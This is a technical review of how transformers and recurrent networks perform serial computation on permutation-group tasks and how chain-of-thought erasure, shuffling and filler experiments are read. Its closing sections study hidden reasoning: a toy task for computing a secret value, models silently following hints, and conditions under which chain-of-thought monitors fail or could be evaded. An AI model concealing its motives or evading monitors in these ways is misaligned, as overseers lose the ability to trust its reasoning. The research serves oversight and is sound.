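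Four-layer transformers predicted all three integers correctly about 98% of the time over positions 17 to 100. A single linear probe could read x from the second layer's output at different positions. Zhang and Li worked out how the first layer's attention output changes when x grows by one, then added that change at one position. The predicted z rose if the input there was b and fell if it was the inverse of b. Adding the change at two positions roughly summed the effects, as the sum for z requires. These results do not identify the whole computation. The transformers' method also failed on longer sequences, with accuracy between 27% and 37% over positions 101 to 128.

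### Recurrent networks that follow one ball at a time

A recurrent network can track partial information that is useless for merging blocks. Suppose it stores only the position of the ball that started under cup 1. It can update this position with each new permutation. But suppose one block of permutations moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 3, and we know only where the next block moves a ball from cup 1. We can't tell where the ball ends up, because that depends on where the next block moves a ball from cup 3.

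The permutations that move the ball to a given cup form a coset of H, the non-normal subgroup of permutations that leave the ball in place. Zhang and Li prove that if an exact partial summary can be updated one element at a time, its possible results are the cosets of some subgroup, normal or not. If neighbouring blocks can also be merged using only their summaries, the subgroup must be normal.

Trained networks show the same difference. Zhang and Li found only normal subgroups in standard transformers, but both normal and non-normal subgroups in LSTMs and GRUs with about the same number of parameters. They present this as an observation, not a limit on what transformers can learn. One transformer with added feedback from earlier positions went through a non-normal stage on S4. It did so again when they repeated the run with the same random seed, but not with two other seeds.

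One LSTM learned S5 almost one ball at a time. Its accuracy first levelled off near 1/24, when it tracked one ball and guessed how the other four were arranged. It then stayed near 1/6 while it tracked two balls, and near 1/2 while it tracked three, before it learned the whole arrangement. It never went through the stage of tracking only parity, where the transformers got stuck. Other recurrent networks learned in different ways, and several learned parity first.

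On A5, all three LSTMs and all three GRUs in the main runs went through a stage where their accuracy was about 1/3. In this stage they tracked two of the five balls, which have 5 × 4 = 20 possible pairs of positions. Three even permutations are consistent with each pair, and the networks guessed among them. On average, about 97% of their wrong answers still had both balls in the right positions. All six networks went on to track the full state almost perfectly, although one LSTM later lost this ability.

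The training settings mattered here as well. With a higher learning rate, the A5 GRUs reached only about 3.5% accuracy after 40,000 training steps and showed no such stage.

A network can reach an accuracy of 1/3 on S3 by counting swaps. On long random sequences from A5, counting does no better than guessing, so the same accuracy shows that the network uses the order of the inputs.

### A dodecahedron inside a GRU

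Zhang and Li then looked in the recurrent states of the six A5 networks for the positions of the two balls. For each of the 20 possible pairs of positions, they averaged each network's state over many sequences. In all three GRUs and one LSTM, three directions in the state stood out as separating these averages. Along those directions, the 20 averages lie almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 pentagonal faces.

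Algebra explains this shape, because the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form a copy of A5. Three of them, including the one that does nothing, leave a given corner in place, just as three even permutations leave two given balls in place. The 20 corners therefore correspond to the 20 pairs of positions. Each input moves the averages approximately as a rotation of the solid would, and one of the 5-cycles, for example, turns them by 72 degrees. Three is also the smallest number of dimensions in which A5 can act linearly without every element acting as the identity.

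The average squared error of the fitted rotations was at most 0.23% of the size of the pattern for the true effect of the inputs, compared with at least 65% for arbitrary rearrangements of the averages. Individual states are less regular than the averages, and the error was between 1.6% and 8.5% when Zhang and Li applied the rotations to single states.

To test whether the networks use these directions, Zhang and Li ran each network on two sequences up to position 50, copied the state's values along the three directions from the first sequence to the second, and continued with the second sequence's remaining inputs. In the two LSTMs where seven directions stood out, they copied all seven.

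If the directions carry the balls' positions, the network should now continue from the donor's positions. It did so in 90.0% to 99.9% of its predictions over the next 50 inputs, depending on the network and the stage of training. Replacing the layer's whole state raised this share by at most 2.5 percentage points. When Zhang and Li instead copied everything except these directions, 89.1% to 99.9% of the predictions still followed the recipient's positions. In the two LSTMs with seven directions, copying only a three- or four-dimensional part of them had little effect.

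The experiment shows that these directions encode the positions of the two balls during this stage of training, and that the later predictions depend on them. It does not show how the network's weights compute each update, or whether the network keeps the same representation after it learns the full state.

Zhang and Li's attempt to replicate the result on S5 only partly succeeded. Before training five LSTMs, they decided that at least three had to reach a particular kind of non-normal stage and pass the tests. Only one reached it. In that network, replacing the full state made every prediction follow the donor. They then tested two of the other LSTMs at a different stage. Replacing the full state had the same effect in both, but one did not meet two of the other criteria. In all three networks, the inputs did not act as linear maps that combine the way the permutations do, so the geometry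 of A5 may not carry over to other groups.

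## Experiments that erase or alter the written reasoning

Changing a recurrent network's state requires access to its internals, but a transformer that writes out its steps keeps its state in text, which an experimenter can delete, cut short or shuffle before asking for the answer. To interpret the result, we need to know what a transformer can compute with and without the text.

### How writing adds depth

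*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can, if it can first write T tokens, one for each gate's output. The position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, also stores the type of the next gate and the index numbers of its two inputs. Attention retrieves the two input values from the question or from earlier in the chain, and the small network that follows computes the gate's output.

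Suppose bits 1 and 2 are the input, gate 3 computes NOT bit 1, and gate 4 computes bit 2 AND gate 3. If bit 1 is 0 and bit 2 is 1, the transformer writes 1 for gate 3, then reads that 1 as input and writes 1 for gate 4. A gate's depth in the circuit doesn't matter, because each token the transformer writes goes back in at the first layer.

This construction uses a different network for each input length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) use one transformer for all lengths. They simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with t tokens, but have to assume slightly unusual forms of attention and normalisation. The table combines the two papers' results for numbers with about log n bits.

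| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| none, or a fixed number | only problems in TC0 |
| a multiple of log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| a multiple of n | every finite-state task, including the five cups |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

In the second row, a constant-depth circuit can do the work of log n passes in a row because such a short chain has few possible versions. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are 1,024 chains of ten tokens. A circuit can examine all of them at once and check, for each token in each chain, whether the transformer would have written it after the ones before. Only one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs its answer. For log₂ n tokens there are n chains, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and constant in depth. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved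 a weaker limit for such short chains, and noted that they knew of no concrete problem where one would help.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain for the five cups must grow faster than log n. He and colleagues conjecture that it needs on the order of n / log n tokens, roughly the number a transformer would write if each pass multiplied about log n elements.

Li, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on S5. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. With a chain of partial products, even networks with few layers learned the task. To test whether the chain helped only by giving the network more labels to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same partial products at the input positions, without writing them out. These networks did much worse. The chain also helped with addition modulo 7, especially on long inputs,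 although that task has a constant-depth solution and so does not require a chain in theory.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

These proofs show that some transformer can solve a task by writing out intermediate steps. He et al. instead ask what an already trained transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought. They prove three theorems, called Necessity, Depth and Locality, which all rest on the fact that running a transformer a constant number of times is a constant-depth computation.

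Necessity is about erasing. The model writes its chain as usual, and the experimenter replaces it with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens, random tokens or a repetition of the question. The theorem is

accuracy after erasing ≤ shallow_n(d, s)

where the right-hand side is the task's ceiling, and d and s depend only on the transformer and the type of replacement. For the proof, note that the passes that wrote the chain no longer affect the answer. Only two stages still matter, producing the replacement and running one final pass, and together they form a constant-depth circuit. On uniform inputs from A5 the ceiling falls to 1/60, so no training method can produce a transformer that stays accurate on long inputs once its chain is gone.

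The Depth theorem concerns how such a chain can come about. Suppose a constant-depth process tries to imitate the model's chains, and let η be the average distance between the two distributions of chains. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no chain in common. Then

accuracy of the model − shallow_n(d, s) ≤ η

To prove this, He and colleagues replace the model's chain with the imitation. This lowers accuracy by at most η. But the imitation doesn't depend on the original chain, so Necessity applies and the new accuracy is at most the ceiling. For a model that always writes the correct running products in A5, η is one minus the probability that the imitator writes the whole chain correctly. That probability is therefore at most about 1/60.

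The theorem also covers models that write a whole draft at once and revise it a fixed number of times, as some diffusion language models do. Constant-depth processes like these cannot produce the chain, but logarithmic-depth ones can, because the pairwise method computes all the running products in about log₂ n rounds. The theorem therefore does not show that each token needs its own step.

According to Locality, a constant-depth circuit given the question and the finished chain can find the answer at least as accurately as the model, because the model's own final pass is such a circuit. If the chain is changed, the model still can't do better than the best constant-depth circuit given the question and the altered chain. The conclusion of He and colleagues that all the serial work happens in the chain is right for inputs of growing length, but a real model's final pass can still do a fair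 amount of work on short ones. For example, the eight-layer networks tracked about 110 elements of A5 without a chain.

Locality also makes a drop in accuracy harder to interpret than no drop. If accuracy survives a change, the answer was readable from what remained, but a drop may only mean that the model reads altered text badly. A proof by He and colleagues uses two transformers that write identical chains: the n running products followed by 2n + 1 copies of the answer. The first outputs the most common token in the chain, so shuffling the tokens does no harm. The second checks that the chain is in order and outputs a fixed element if it isn't. When they built both by hand, shuffling left the first at 100% accuracy and reduced the second to between 1.5% and 1.8%. Two networks that they trained on the same chains were affected similarly by shuffling, so such pairs may be rare in practice.

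### Small transformers without their chain

He et al. trained four-layer transformers to multiply sequences of elements from the group A5, writing the running product after each element. The transformers got every answer right at all lengths up to 128. Erasing the written products reduced accuracy to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Guessing would give 1.67%.

The ceiling explains only part of the drop, although the numbers match it. The networks also fell to chance on inputs of eight elements, although four-layer networks trained without a chain can track about 30 elements. They did the same on addition modulo 60 and on A4 × C5, where the ceiling is 1. On parity they dropped from 100% to about 50%, although networks can learn that task without a chain. The likely reason is that the chain's last token is already the answer, so the final pass only had to learn to copy it and had nothing to copy when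 the chain was removed. For A5, the theorem implies that no other training could have prevented the drop on long enough inputs.

In another experiment, the networks wrote only every k-th running product. These networks all stayed at the baseline, and only those that wrote every product succeeded. He and colleagues take this as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input. But a chain with every second product also grows with the input, and each of its tokens only requires multiplying the last product by two new elements. Four layers should be enough for that, so training probably failed for another reason. One possible reason is that the easiest label now depends on two elements instead of one.

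Networks still depended on the chain after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it correct ones. He and colleagues first trained networks on chains for 32 elements of A5, stopping well before the networks were perfect. They then rewarded only correct final answers, using three standard algorithms. Accuracy ended between 70.9% and 80.4% with the chain and between 1.4% and 1.9% without it. The networks always had their chain during this training, so they were never rewarded for answering without it.

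### A5 in words

Large models can attempt the same task in ordinary language. In an experiment by He and colleagues, each element of A5 had the name of an orientation, such as "Upright-North". The prompt contained a series of rotations and a table showing where each rotation leads from each orientation, and the model had to give the final orientation. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 reasoning models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before the experimenters forced an answer. In a second condition, they replaced the finished chain of thought with filler of the same length.

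The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, with its chain of thought and with filler. Each entry is based on 200 problems. Only the first task lacks a constant-depth solution, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ.

| Task | Guessing baseline | 4 inputs | 6 inputs | 8 inputs | 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1.7% | 62% / 1% | 37% / 2% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Addition modulo 60 | 1.7% | 60% / 1% | 32% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
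| A4 × C5 | 1.7% | 65% / 3% | 45% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |
| Parity | 50% | 64% / 56% | 73% / 51% | 72% / 44% | 91% / 48% |
| Counting marked items | not given | 99% / 97% | 99% / 65% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% |

Without their chain of thought, none of the four Qwen3 models scored above 3% on A5. They did just as badly on the two solvable groups, so the theorem's upper limit on accuracy cannot explain the low scores. Before the experiment, He and colleagues had expected filler to do almost no harm on the solvable groups and on counting. They report that this expectation was wrong, and point out that the theorem does not predict how far a model's accuracy falls when the limit is 1.

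Limited depth is an unlikely explanation even for A5, because the pairwise method takes only two rounds for four rotations and a model of this size has dozens of layers. The wording also hides the shortcuts, since all three groups use the same names and differ only in their tables. To add modulo 60, a model would first have to work out how to number the orientations. Looking up one rotation after another is the obvious method, and the models apparently used it for every group.

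The falling accuracy with the chain is no better evidence of a depth limit. He and colleagues connect it to the Depth theorem because the experiment capped the chain at 2,048 tokens. But sixteen rotations need only sixteen intermediate orientations, which would use a small part of that budget. The models more likely made mistakes in the lookups or spent their tokens inefficiently. Chains shorter than 512 tokens did not help at all.

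### Erasing and truncating solutions to mathematics problems

Researchers were editing chains of thought long before they could compare the results with a ceiling. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several of the usual tests, including cutting the chain short, adding mistakes to it and replacing it with filler. It found that models relied on their chains much more on some tasks than on others, and that this reliance was not closely related to how much the chain improved accuracy.

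He and colleagues ran tests of this kind on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They used Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. After changing a chain, they made the model state its answer immediately, which kept it from writing out new reasoning. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found that without its original chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of AIME 2025 when it could write freely, but none when it had to answer at once.

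Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. The models clearly depended on their chains, but this does not show that the problems are serial. Nobody knows the ceiling of mathematics problems in general, and the idea means little for a fixed list of 500, because a circuit could store all the answers. The Qwen3 results on counting show that the drop can be large even on a task that needs no serial work.

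The remaining accuracy is equally hard to interpret. On MATH-500 it was between 13% and 33%, and highest for the largest model. He and colleagues infer that larger models solve more problems in one pass, but some of those answers may come from memory. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) finds that the accuracy gap between questions a model saw in training and new ones widens sharply as more of the chain is removed.

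The replacement text can itself lower accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of words such as animal names reduced one model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero, partly because the model stopped giving its answers in the required format. He et al. guard against this by comparing filler with random tokens, a repeated question and an empty chain, and the four results are within 11 points of each other. They also tested 19 Qwen3 checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning, some with correct rewards and some with random ones. Filler lowered their MATH-500 scores by 29 to 66 points. Every checkpoint scored lower with filler than with an empty chain, by up to 9 points, so a small part of the loss comes from the filler itself.

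When the experimenters kept only the beginning of Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on AIME 2024 problems, accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the answer.

| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Kept part contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The answer therefore usually appears well into the chain, and the model then seems to read it off. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) confirms that some models rely strongly on a stated answer. Garcia gave models worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and introduced errors into the last third. The score of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the line "The answer is ..." and kept the rest of the reasoning, the same kind of errors lowered the score by only 4 points. Most of the original drop came from changing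 the stated answer, not from breaking the calculation.

In the reverse test, models with about seven billion parameters got almost nothing right when correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line. The effect was much weaker in larger models, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. Garcia also found that models rarely settle on an answer early while they write. A model may thus need the steps to produce the answer but ignore them once the answer is written, so an experiment that edits finished chains can miss the steps' importance.

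An unfinished chain can be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) limited the number of tokens on AIME problems, and Gemini solved 67% with no reasoning but 17% with a truncated chain. The truncated chain can't have made the problems more serial, so the drop must come from how the model handles interrupted text.

### Shuffling the steps

He and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for the four models, even though the order of the steps matters so much for solving a problem. Locality makes this less surprising, because a finished chain usually has a sentence that states the answer, and a single pass can find that sentence wherever it is.

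Shuffling the individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing the chain. Qwen3-32B fell to 0% on AIME and 33.3% on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. attribute this to the model having to put the tokens back in order, which they call serial work. They don't prove this, and their own pair of transformers with identical chains shows that a drop after shuffling may not be evidence about the chain. Shuffling also destroys information, because when a chain contains thousands of numbers and words split into pieces, a model of any depth may be unable to tell which pieces belonged together.

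Chen and colleagues compared shuffling lines, words and tokens on AIME 2025 and on CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had to answer immediately.

| Chain | AIME: OLMo-3.1-32B | AIME: GPT-OSS-120B | AIME: DeepSeek-V3.1 | Code: OLMo-3.1-32B | Code: GPT-OSS-120B | Code: DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
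| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| No chain | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

On AIME, two of the three models did as well with the chain's words shuffled as with the original chain. Shuffling words keeps every number whole, whereas shuffling tokens can split numbers up. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero, but hiding all the letters did not lower it. This fits a model that picks out a number the chain marks as the answer, perhaps by repeating it.

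The paper's abstract reports that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point, but on code OLMo lost almost ten points and GPT-OSS lost seven. A program is a long answer whose parts have to be in the right order, so a model can't simply pick it out of shuffled text.

The fact that models can read their reasoning steps in any order does not imply that they can also generate them in parallel, which Chen and colleagues suggest might be possible. Suppose a model tracks five cups and ends its chain with "the ball is under cup 4". Shuffling the sentences leaves this one intact, but by the Depth theorem no constant-depth process could have written it reliably. Order also matters when models learn to write chains. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that models were less accurate after training on example solutions whose steps had been shuffled.

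### Filler tokens add width

Replacing a chain of thought with filler tokens tests whether the chain helps through its content or just by giving the model more computation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, filler was no better than an immediate answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can nevertheless learn to use it.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" mainly uses a task called 3SUM, in which a model gets a list of digit pairs and must say whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10 in both digits. For example, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A four-layer transformer failed on longer lists when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots stood between the question and the answer.

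Each dot can add two entries of the list and, in the next layer, check whether a third entry brings the sum to zero. The final position then checks whether any dot's check succeeded. A list of twelve entries has 66 pairs, and the network can process them all at once because no dot depends on another's result. The dots therefore allow more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps.

A transformer with polynomially many filler tokens therefore stays within TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Filler cannot replace the chain of thought on the five-cup task unless TC0 equals NC1.

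Training the network to use the dots was difficult. Pfau and colleagues had to mix in written chains that list the sum of every pair, so that each dot had a corresponding written step. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach the network to use the dots. This makes sense, because results can pass from one dot to another at most as many times as the network has layers.

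More recent language models benefit from filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, forced to answer without reasoning, improved from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems when the prompt contained filler such as a list of numbers. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in two open-weight models. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, since those positions cannot attend to the question.

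To find out what happens at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues converted the vectors in each layer directly into predicted tokens. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The filler computation therefore resembled a single forward pass with more positions to work in, rather than a chain of thought without words.

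The model also used what it stored at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention data at these positions from one system of equations into another that differed in an intermediate value. This changed the answer in 35% of cases. In 6% the model gave the exact answer to the system the data came from, and more often that answer only became more likely. The systems had a short, fixed sequence of intermediate values, so these gains are compatible with the limit on depth.

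A model can gain depth without writing readable text if it feeds its internal vectors back through the same layers. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of such models, explains that filler adds workspace while repetition adds sequential steps. With enough filler, a number of repetitions proportional to log n is enough for the five cups. If the conjecture of He and colleagues is right, a written chain needs many more passes, because a token carries only a few bits to the next pass, while a set of vectors can carry the results for all positions at once. Necessity and Depth also apply to these models, with the sequence of vectors in place of the text.

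## What toy results can show about reasoning and deception

Most toy studies of serial reasoning rely on the same argument, though they seldom write it out:

1. The model solved the task.
2. No shallow computation solves the task.
3. So the model computed serially, either in the text it wrote or in a state it carried from one input to the next.

The conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same inputs, lengths and accuracy, and usually they are not. Experimenters measure accuracy on a few thousand inputs of moderate length, whereas the proofs are about all inputs, or about random inputs whose length grows without limit.

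### How the argument fails

If the task's group is solvable, a shallow computation can solve the task at every length. A model that tracks three or four cups perfectly may therefore have found the answer by counting in a fixed number of rounds, and testing it on longer lists of moves cannot rule that out.

With a non-solvable group, shallow computation fails only on long inputs. A 32-layer model that merged updates perfectly in pairs could track five cups through 2³² swaps, about four billion. Trained networks do much worse, but if the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted for A5 held at that depth, a trained 32-layer network could still handle about 1,000 elements. A test on 50 swaps therefore can't show that a model followed them one at a time.

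A model can score far above chance by counting. On long sequences from A4 × C5, a network that counts and guesses the rest is right 25% of the time, fifteen times the guessing baseline. He and colleagues also wrote a circuit by hand for S5 that only counts odd permutations and then guesses. It scored between 1.6% and 2.1%, about double the baseline of 1/120. Neither model solved the task, so neither score is evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

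The input distribution can also make a hard task easy. Suppose each sequence has 50 elements of A5, and each element is the identity with probability 98%. About 98% of the sequences then contain at most three non-identity elements. A shallow circuit can find those elements and look up their product, so it gets almost every test item right even though A5 is non-solvable.

Even if both premises hold, "serially" means only that the computation's depth grows with the input, so the model need not have taken one step per input.

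Some studies conclude that a task is serial because a model fails at it. This inference is also unreliable, since training often fails to find a shallow solution even when one exists.

### A test of hidden reasoning in two architectures

One published toy experiment asked which architectures can reason serially without writing the steps down. The model reads a list of words such as "two", "double", "one" and "triple", and has two jobs. Openly, it writes the running total of letters modulo 5. In secret, it has to carry out the operations that the words name, also modulo 5, and it may write only the final result. If the hidden value starts at 0, an example looks like this:

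| Word | Letters so far, modulo 5 (written) | Hidden value (not written) |
|---|---|---|
| two | 3 | 2 |
| double | 4 | 4 |
| one | 2 | 0 |
| triple | 3 | 0 |

The setup separates hidden work from visible work. The letter counts determine every digit in the middle column, so a model that does the visible task correctly can't use those digits to store the hidden value. A transformer has to compute the hidden value within the depth of one forward pass.

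But the hidden task is solvable. Every word turns the value x into ax + b modulo 5, where a is 1, 2, 3 or 4. These maps form a group of 20 elements, and every group with fewer than 60 elements is solvable. The additions form a normal subgroup, a copy of C5, and the quotient is a copy of C4 that corresponds to the multiplications.

The shortcut is the same as for the car on the circular road. Each added number is multiplied by all the multipliers after it, so the example gives 2·2·3 + 1·3 = 15, which is 0 modulo 5. One round of counting gives the combined multiplier for each added number, since tripling modulo 5 has the same effect as doubling three times. A second round adds up the results. Liu and colleagues' scheme does this in four layers for a list of any length.

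The experiment compared a four-layer transformer with a four-layer Mamba. The transformer did better, although the author had expected the opposite because Mamba is recurrent. Mamba updates each coordinate of its state separately, and when the author let the coordinates mix, the network learned the task. Removing the nonlinear function after the mixing step improved the results slightly.

These results agree with the proofs about state-space models, so the experiment is decent evidence that a recurrent state can carry this kind of information without any text. It isn't evidence of serial reasoning, because the task doesn't require any.

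The sparse matrices of Terzić and colleagues and the reflections that Fujii and Yamakita added to Mamba-3 both mix coordinates and still allow a fast scan. The author had taken some comfort from how inefficient the network became when its coordinates were mixed, but these results remove that reassurance.

The experiment also found that a transformer needed about three more layers for each additional hidden step, where the author had expected one. This estimate came from five transformers with one to five layers. At three layers per step, the deepest would have managed only one or two more steps than the shallowest, which is very little data for estimating a slope. Each network's score was also roughly the longest list it had solved so far, not its accuracy at each length.

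Four layers are enough in theory for lists of any length, so the figure of three layers per step probably reflects how the networks were trained more than what they can compute. They got a label for the hidden value only at the end of each list, and in experiments by He and colleagues, networks trained that way failed even at addition.

A reader of the study objected that toy tasks restrict what tokens can carry. A language model infers a great deal from ordinary prose that nobody stated, such as who probably wrote it. Later passes can use whatever the earlier text implies, and an overseer may not notice. A line of digits leaves almost no room for this. The reader concluded that such tasks test one kind of hidden reasoning, the kind that stays inside the network, but not hidden reasoning in general. The author agreed that it was a good point, and I see no way around it within the toy setting: 

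the rule that keeps the hidden value out of the text keeps everything else out too.

### Do hard tasks make models reason in the open?

Researchers cannot easily observe a model's motives, so many study hints instead. They add a suggested answer to a question, then check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the chain of thought mentions it. They use a hint that changes the answer but goes unmentioned as a proxy for a hidden motive.

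Early results were discouraging. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention an influential cue much more often than older models, but warns that this does not make them highly faithful.

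Measured acknowledgment rates also depend on the counting method and on which text is examined. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that open models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automated judge and 82.6% according to another method. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking text but in none of its final answers, so an overseer who saw only the answers would have missed every acknowledgment.

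Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a more hopeful reading in 2025. Copying a suggested answer takes no reasoning, so the chain of thought in these tests may be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. They argued that if the model has to reason to use the hint, the reasoning should appear in the text. Their tests on Gemini models supported this.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. They used science questions that each model could usually answer correctly and added hints that pointed to a wrong option. With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than it chose that option without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that the model had to decode, the largest difference was 5 points, and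 models that followed the hint generally wrote out the decoding.

In a further experiment, Dhoot and Hao used five families of coded hints at three levels of difficulty. None of the families is serial in the algebraic sense.

| Family | Example | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (X + D) modulo 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on | two lookups and a sum |
| Large products | (4657 × 3286) modulo 4 | only the last two digits of each number matter |
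| Repeated updates | replace x with 83x + 15 modulo 97, three times | merge the updates in pairs |
| Elimination | the option is not A, and its position is odd | check all conditions at once |
| Indirection | compute m, then take the letter at position m of CBDA | a sum and a lookup |

The longest of these hints has eight repeated updates, which pairwise merging handles in three rounds. The product hints don't get harder as the numbers get longer, because 100 is divisible by 4. This may partly explain why accuracy without a chain of thought barely changed across the difficulty levels within a family.

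So when a model needed its chain of thought to decode a hint, the cause was what that model had learned, not a limit on all transformers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do the large products without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo3-32B could decode almost nothing without a chain.

Dhoot and Hao found little or no correlation between how much a model needed its chain of thought and how often it concealed its use of a hint. Concealment never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task. If models were open only because they needed to write out their reasoning, they should have hidden their use of the hints they could decode silently, but they mostly disclosed it. Much of today's openness therefore looks like a habit from training, which, as Dhoot and Hao point out, could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

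They also acknowledge that their main result does not show why a model ignores a coded hint. The model may be unable to decode the hint, or it may be less inclined to follow hints once it starts reasoning.

### What a necessary chain leaves open

A decision to mislead may need very little serial computation. A long deceptive plan might need more, but giving a false answer after noticing one fact in the prompt takes only a lookup and a comparison, however hard the surrounding task is. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis in which a model needs its chain of thought to convert laboratory values into other units, but the patient's age can still influence the answer within a single forward pass.

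Their experiments show that an influence can go unmentioned even when the model needs its chain to reach the answer. In the main one, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions. For each fact about a patient, they compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with the fact in the prompt (p₁₁) and without it (p₀₁). The fact must then have influenced at least the share

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

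of the correct answers. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, for example, R is 20%. To rule out rationalisation, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain.

In these cases the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never used either fact as a reason. Bürger and colleagues then took chains that the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and had the model answer from the old chain. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. The facts must have affected the answers mostly by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it.

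The tasks were harmless and the models had at most 31 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how often a frontier model would hide a motive. It does show that a necessary chain of thought is not always transparent. Bürger and colleagues conjecture that monitoring becomes reliable when a model needs many consecutive forward passes for what the monitor is meant to detect.

He and colleagues state that none of their results "requires the chain to be faithful or human-readable". A model has to do the serial work for long A5 products in its chain, but it could do so in symbols that no reader can interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that in 2025 stress tests, models that needed their chain struggled to evade a monitor while still performing well, though the group expects that enough training would eventually make evasion possible.

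Natural tasks also have no known ceiling, because nobody can specify the states, updates and input distribution for "deceive the user about the test results" as we can for A5. Complexity theory offers some support for the view that planning is serial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve a general form of planning under uncertainty. But the proof concerns the worst case, and an actual scheme may be easier to plan.

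Models differ in what they can do without a written chain of thought, and the differences are likely to grow. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that OpenAI research found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their chains contain. Pachocki expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains.

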